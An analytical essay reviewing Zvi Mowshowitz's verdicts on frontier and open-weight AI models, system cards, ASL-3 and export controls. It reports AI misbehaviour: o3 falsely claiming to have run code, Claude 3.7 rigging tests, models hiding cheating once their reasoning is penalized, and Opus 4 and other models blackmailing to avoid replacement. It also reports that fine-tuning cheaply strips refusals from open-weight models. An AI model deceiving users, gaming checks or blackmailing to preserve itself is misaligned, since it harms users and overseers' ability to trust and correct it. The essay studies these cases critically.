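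OpenAI's own figures supported this. In its system card for o3, the model gave false answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for o1. (The December card gave 20% for o1.) o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 because it attempted more questions, but that is little help to users who can't tell which answers are wrong. The research group Transluce tested a pre-release version and found that o3 often claimed to have run code it had no means of running, then defended the claim when questioned. In one case, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. These findings make it unlikely that the problems Mowshowitz reported were limited to a few unlucky users.

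He connected o3's fabrications with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the stated goal of a task while defeating its purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for this. When asked to write code that passed a test, it might write a test that always passed and not tell the user. Both models were trained partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes, so a convincing fake can earn the same reward as real work.

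Mowshowitz argues that penalizing a model for cheating can make the problem worse. A developer can penalize only the cheating it detects, so training favors cheating that it misses. The model may also learn to avoid cheating only during training. The danger is greatest when the developer penalizes what the model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. The model can stop writing "I will fake this" and fake it anyway, and the developer loses its best evidence of the cheating. Mowshowitz calls penalizing the chain of thought "The Most Forbidden Technique" and was relieved that o3's reasoning still seemed to show its intentions openly.

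This last part already had experimental support. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The broader claim, that penalizing any visible cheating leads to hidden cheating, had less evidence. When Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 did much less reward hacking than Claude 3.7, Mowshowitz welcomed this as a large improvement. By his own argument, though, some of the drop could have come from cheating that Anthropic's tests no longer caught.

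### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) requires stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, as well as measures against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it, though it had not established this.

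Mowshowitz had wanted developers to reason this way since GPT-4. "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in", he wrote in *Claude 4 You*. But he questioned one of the tests behind the decision. In a trial on biological weapons, participants without the model scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Mowshowitz pointed out that no model could reach a threshold of five times the baseline, because that would require a score of 125%.

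Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably find that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3 and lower it to ASL-2, and said in advance that this would show the system working. Anthropic instead kept the safeguards, and released Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 later in 2025. This outcome makes his argument for acting early look better, since Anthropic did not have to withdraw the precaution as a false alarm.

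Alongside his praise, Mowshowitz made a serious complaint that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security standard nine days before the release. Its defenses no longer had to withstand an employee with access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that, and Mowshowitz mostly sided with him because the exemption could cover a great many employees. Even if the change was harmless, he thought, its timing made it look as if Anthropic had lowered the standard because it was about to miss it.

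Most of the public argument was about the model's behavior in tests. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a company and read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer replacing it was having an affair. It was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only accept replacement or blackmail the engineer. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that its successor shared its values. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with managers.

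Mowshowitz called such behavior an early warning about future models, but not yet a big deal in practice. He was much angrier at the people who attacked Anthropic for publishing it. He thought that punishing a company for disclosing behavior it had looked for would teach every company to stop looking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of AI companies, made the same argument at length.

Mowshowitz also expected other developers' models to blackmail. He acknowledged that he had little evidence at the time beyond a statement by the researcher Aengus Lynch. In June 2025 Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80%. Mowshowitz was right about the general pattern but less accurate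 about o3, which he had said would do the same "with far less provocation". o3 often misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version it blackmailed in only 9% of runs.

### What the Opus 4 card could establish

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether Opus 4's system card would have looked any different if the model were deceptive and misaligned. Anthropic tested many snapshots during training and used the results to guide further training. A developer that keeps doing this until a version passes may end up with a well-behaved model or with one that has only learned to recognize the tests. Opus 4 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was probably in a safety test. The evaluator Apollo Research had found so much scheming in an early snapshot that it advised against deploying that snapshot, even internally. Anthropic believed it had fixed the problem, but did not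 have Apollo test the final model.

An Anthropic researcher replied that the company's argument for release was mainly that Opus 4 could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that the alignment tests were never meant as that argument. The researcher added that the team had searched for bad behavior in flexible ways and had not trained very hard against what it found. This is a reasonable defense of the release, but in making it the researcher concedes much of nostalgebraist's point about the alignment tests. The defense will also no longer hold once models are capable enough to do serious damage.

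Mowshowitz himself wrote that the lack of deception was good news unless the model had recognised the tests, but he set that worry aside because so much else in the card counted against that explanation. He too wanted Apollo to try again. His enthusiasm for the card is easier to defend as praise for disclosure than as confidence in the model.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), argues that Anthropic failed to keep a promise it made in 2023 to define ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic told Lovely that a revision in October 2024 had superseded that policy, and later that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. Together with the late security change, this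 weakens Mowshowitz's judgment that Anthropic had followed the spirit of its policy. The company had done so in deciding to apply ASL-3, but had been looser about what the levels required.

### Changing trust in the developers

In 2023 Mowshowitz gave OpenAI considerable credit for starting to test for serious dangers, but the o1 system card damaged that trust. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made it affirm almost anything users told it, and OpenAI had to withdraw the update. Mowshowitz began calling the model "the absurd sycophant". By May he thought OpenAI probably had a much worse problem than Anthropic with models that resist shutdown. The GPT-5 system card that August met one of his standards better. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, which was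 close to the reasoning he had praised in Anthropic.

He had lost confidence in Google by February 2024, when Gemini's image generator added racial diversity to pictures where it was historically wrong, including pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped it from generating people. Mowshowitz cared less about the political row than about a leading company releasing a model he considered obviously misaligned. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 without a safety report. According to Lovely's article, the report came weeks later and had few details. Mowshowitz criticized this, and contrasted the short, late documents of other developers with the 123 pages that Anthropic published alongside Claude 4.

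xAI gave him less to work with. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one only in August. Days before the launch, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Mowshowitz titled his post on the company's safety practices *Worse Than MechaHitler*, since he considered the missing safety work the bigger problem.

His trust in Anthropic rose in 2025, partly because of how it handled its mistakes. The company disclosed that it had accidentally left a safety dataset out of Opus 4's training, and that early versions had followed harmful instructions as a result. Mowshowitz said this raised his trust on balance, because Anthropic had found the error by testing and disclosed it. That gives developers a good reason to be open, but it also means his trust depends more on a company's candour than on the safety of its models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his November 2026 review,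 he agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

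## His verdicts on open-weight and Chinese models

Mowshowitz objects to open releases of highly capable models, though he has often liked the models themselves. His main reason is that a developer cannot withdraw a faulty model after publishing its weights. OpenAI was able to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because it had kept the weights private.

### The argument over open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade said doing this to Meta's Llama 3 70B took minutes and cost 50 cents. The unrestricted version then stays available permanently, since nobody can recall the copies. In *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), Mowshowitz added that a release also gives away whatever others can cheaply build from it. He accepted Claude's estimate that DeepSeek had spent only $2 million to $3 million on computing to turn v3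 into a reasoning model, r1. If that is right, publishing a base model is nearly the same as publishing a reasoning version of it.

He does not object to open models below some level of capability. Above that level, he expects terrorists and criminals to use them. He also fears a slower process, in which people and companies hand more and more decisions to AI because anyone who refuses falls behind. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and he thinks a government could stop it only by monitoring computers everywhere once the weights are public.

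Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the opposite case in an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models let developers protect their data, control their own systems and save money. He also argued that open models are safer, because many outsiders can inspect them and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check. He did not believe that closing models would keep them from China, whose skilled spies could carry one out on a thumb drive. He thought closing them would instead leave the best AI with a few big companies and hostile states, while universities and startups went without.

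Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, broadly agreed in *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*. He argued that scientists and regulators need open models close to the state of the art to understand where the technology is going. He thought that crippling America's open ecosystem would do far more harm than good until somebody could measure near-catastrophic risks. He was less impressed by Meta's claim to be "open source", since the company did not document its training data and its license was closer to a freeware license.

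In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), Mowshowitz replied to Zuckerberg, who had compared open AI to Linux, the open-source operating system. Mowshowitz pointed out that Linux users want their own systems to be safe, which also protects everyone else, while some AI users will want a model that is dangerous to others. He saw no sense in giving attackers the same tools as Meta, since Meta can defend its social networks because its tools are better than theirs. On espionage, he agreed that the AI companies' security was woefully inadequate, but concluded that they should improve it. He also quoted Lennart Heim, who noted that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, while a public release gives it to everyone. Mowshowitz went too far in saying that Zuckerberg never mentions catastrophic risk, since by Lambert's account Zuckerberg's essay discusses rogue AI and runaway models as kinds of unintentional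 harm.

Lambert's point about measurement is harder to answer. Mowshowitz wanted a limit but did not say where it should be, and he agreed that the releases so far had been fine, so a regulator would have little to apply. But waiting for clear evidence of harm is a poor policy when nobody can take back released weights. Much therefore depends on whether tests before release can find the danger in time.

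### Llama 3.1: a good model and a worrying precedent

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 added one with 405 billion. Mowshowitz judged this version the best open model, but not as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He got less feedback than usual, though what he got was consistent. Meta's human raters clearly preferred GPT-4o to the 405B model. They did not prefer Sonnet to it, but Mowshowitz kept Sonnet as his main model. He expected people to use the 405B model mostly to train other models, since anyone who just wanted a chatbot had better options.

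Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page now gives the model 128 on the group's capabilities index, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Sonnet. So he was right about Sonnet but slightly underrated Llama against GPT-4o, at least on tests. His ranking is easier to defend for someone choosing a product. One user he quoted complained that Llama had a worse API and could not handle images, and compared it to Linux on the desktop.

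Meta reported that the model gave "insignificant uplift" to people attempting cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz thought this meant little unless the testers could fine-tune the model and had a version without safeguards, as attackers would. He was over 99% confident that the model was safe enough, but only because other GPT-4-class models had turned out to be. Meta's tests had not shown this, and he expected similar tests to miss the danger in some later model. He approved of this release but was dismayed that Zuckerberg seemed committed to releasing whatever came next. Zuckerberg had earlier talked of opening some models and perhaps not others, which Mowshowitz had found reasonable.

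### DeepSeek v3 and the export controls

DeepSeek v3 can leave most of its parameters idle because it is a "mixture of experts". Parts of its network consist of many separate blocks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The whole model still has to sit in memory, but only the 37 billion active parameters add to the computing. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed in training is

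*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. With about 15 trillion tokens, v3 needed roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every parameter for every token, needed 3.8 × 10²⁵, over eleven times as many.

DeepSeek calculated the $5.5 million figure by pricing the training run at $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. Mowshowitz thought the hourly price was, if anything, too high, and noted that companies normally leave other costs out of such figures. But many people took the number as the full cost of building r1. In *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), he listed what it omits. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of chips, which cost far more than $5.5 million to assemble. The figure also excludes the further training that produced r1, the data, the engineers' pay and the research behind the method.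 Lambert thought a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million.

The H800 is a weaker version of Nvidia's best chip at the time, made for China to comply with American export controls. Some observers concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped DeepSeek by forcing it to be efficient. Mowshowitz accepted that scarcity had made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive, but he still read the result as an argument for strong controls, because it showed that the company was short of chips and would have built something better with more.

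One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that, in the longer term, Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will have to develop their own, and the United States will have created a competitor in a market it used to dominate. The evidence from 2025 favors Mowshowitz in the short run. In *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* (2025), he relayed a report by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu that DeepSeek had delayed its next major model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The delay shows that Huawei was behind in 2025, which is compatible with the reader's prediction. Mowshowitz's position is also hard to test, since he counts both DeepSeek's successes and its delays in favor of the controls.

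### DeepSeek r1 and the January panic

DeepSeek made r1 in January 2025 by giving v3 problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right, with almost no constraints on its reasoning. Mowshowitz rated r1 "a notch below o1" and further behind o1 pro. Even Teortaxes, usually an admirer of DeepSeek, agreed that o1 was substantially ahead, especially on work that takes many rounds. But r1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Mowshowitz thought the real saving was closer to tenfold than thirtyfold because users also pay for r1's reasoning. A reader corrected him, pointing out that OpenAI charges for o1's hidden reasoning too.

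Users could read r1's reasoning in full, and Mowshowitz often found it more useful than the answer. It showed him how the model had understood his question and what to change in the prompt. In the reasoning, he also saw r1 make repeated errors, drift briefly into Chinese and end up guessing on a game theory puzzle that another user said it had solved. He was unimpressed by its fiction, which some users loved. DeepSeek's website cut off answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, though people running the full model elsewhere mostly got reasonable ones.

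About a week after the release, DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's App Store. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 16.91%. Mowshowitz wrote several posts against the panic. He argued that people would use more AI as it got cheaper, and that a company with more chips could apply DeepSeek's methods and get a better model. Noam Brown of OpenAI said much the same. Both had a financial interest, since Brown's employer was raising money for computing and Mowshowitz owned Nvidia shares and bought more that day. But Morgan Stanley found that its industry contacts had not changed their plans to buy chips. The timing supports Mowshowitz too, because the technical news was already public and only the app's popularity was new.

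He also rejected the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that China had "roughly caught up", but accepted his main point that a strategy is fragile if it depends on a lasting American lead. He feared that the panic would lead to a reckless race, with the United States dropping precautions to stay ahead.

### Llama 4 and the Arena score

Willison quotes Zuckerberg telling investors in January 2025 that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead". Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025), Mowshowitz called them "deeply disappointing" and said he had never seen such a negative reaction to a release.

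Maverick's Arena rating of 1417 put it in second place, but Meta's announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. That version's answers were long, flattering and full of emojis and jokes. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) describes the version that people could download as quite smart, with a reasonable tone. People could therefore learn little from the rating about the model they were getting, and Lambert thought the Arena version had done most of the damage to Llama 4's reputation.

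One of Mowshowitz's readers suspected a second problem, that Meta had entered several variants anonymously and publicized only the best result. Based on a Reddit thread, the reader believed there were at least seven. If seven variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will be, on average, about 1.35 standard deviations above their true level. Mowshowitz thought that Meta had tuned the model for Arena or something similar, but he doubted a separate accusation that it had deliberately trained on test questions.

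His verdict on the released models rests on more than Arena. Maverick scored 4.38% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and did historically badly on a test of understanding long stories, although Meta had advertised its ability to handle very long texts. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked both released models among the best non-reasoning models, and Lambert suspected that faulty hosting caused some of the strangest early results. "Disappointing" seems a fair description of models from a company that had promised to lead, but the title's "not good for anything" is an exaggeration.

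The release lowered his opinion of Meta. In 2024 he had treated its claims as ordinary corporate hype, but now he put it among the developers whose claims about their models he would not trust. He also dropped it from the leading group, while keeping DeepSeek in it. He named Google America's open-model champion for its small Gemma 3 models.

### Kimi K2, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It extends DeepSeek's design to a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Mowshowitz called it a good model for its price and plausibly the best for creative writing, where it came first on two benchmarks. He wondered how much of its appeal came from sounding different from American models, whose habits readers had learned to recognize. He did not consider it a frontier model overall because it did poorly on hallucinations and other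 private tests, though he had not yet used it himself. He told readers to expect a reasoning version and not to panic when it came. That version came out in November (Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, 2025).

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears in these reviews mostly as a comparison. When DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate r1, those built on Qwen did better on benchmarks than those built on Llama. Lambert gave Qwen more credit because Qwen 2.5 came in seven sizes, so people could run it on very different hardware. He thought this range mattered more to users of open models than having the single best one. A review that mainly compares a flagship with Claude or GPT can easily miss this.

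OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b, in August 2025. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), Mowshowitz judged them clearly good at scientific and mathematical reasoning, but users found they knew very little about anything else. He warned that some poor results came from badly configured hosts. On Håvard Ihle's machine-learning tasks, the larger model scored 35.5% through one set of providers and 40.2% through another.

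He praised OpenAI's safety testing of its GPT-OSS models, which was close to what he had wanted from Meta. OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further on biology and hacking. Even this version did not reach the "High" danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He still called the release a "huge mistake", because Chinese companies could study the models' unfiltered reasoning and train on it. His concern is plausible, but he may have overestimated how much those companies could learn. Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, ranked GPT-OSS-120b behind both DeepSeek r1 and the largest Qwen 3 model in intelligence, though ahead in efficiency.

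### Did he underrate them?

Mowshowitz usually names the closed models that an open one falls short of, and seldom estimates the gap in months. In his reviews, open models typically come close to the leaders on benchmarks but do worse in use. He repeated this judgment in December 2025 in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, where he said the model did not appear to be at the frontier. He had asked for people's experiences with it and took the near-absence of replies as a bad sign, but it may reflect his mostly Western audience as much as the model.

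Test results put the gap between open-weight and closed models at a few months or less. Llama 3.1 405B came out ten weeks after GPT-4o, and Epoch now ranks the two as equal. According to Moonshot, its Kimi K2 Thinking set records on some benchmarks in November 2025. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks in July.

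Mowshowitz was right that none of the open-weight or Chinese models he reviewed had taken the overall lead. But he was probably too quick to treat each one as a cheap follower, because models this close to the lead still make it hard for any country to control who has advanced AI.

### What he thinks policy can still do

In 2024 the leading open developer was Meta, so Mowshowitz could still argue for limiting open models as though American law might be enough. DeepSeek's releases weakened that argument, because the company said it wanted to build human-level AI and publish it, and the American government had almost no leverage over it. After v3 he wrote that "the choices just got harder" and called for talks with China. After r1 he said his short-term plan had barely changed, and admitted that this should make readers suspicious. He still wanted the government to know what the largest laboratories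 were training, and he still wanted better security at those laboratories and cooperation with the American and British AI safety institutes. He did not think any existing alignment method could survive open release, and he also asked for research into ones that could.

DeepSeek may not always publish its models' weights. It released the weights of its V4 models in April and July 2026, but at first offered an August version only through its paid service, and Willison could not confirm whether DeepSeek would release the weights later.

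By the time of GPT-OSS, Mowshowitz had accepted a weaker standard for open releases. OpenAI had asked whether its model was dangerous in absolute terms, and whether it was much more dangerous than existing open models. He thought these were the right questions for a company determined to release weights, because a model that is only as dangerous as existing ones adds little danger. OpenAI answered no to the second question partly because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were already nearly as capable in biology. Mowshowitz was less sure, since one of OpenAI's charts seemed to him to show a substantial jump. He also saw that the next developer could use GPT-OSS as its baseline, release something slightly more capable, and give the same answer.
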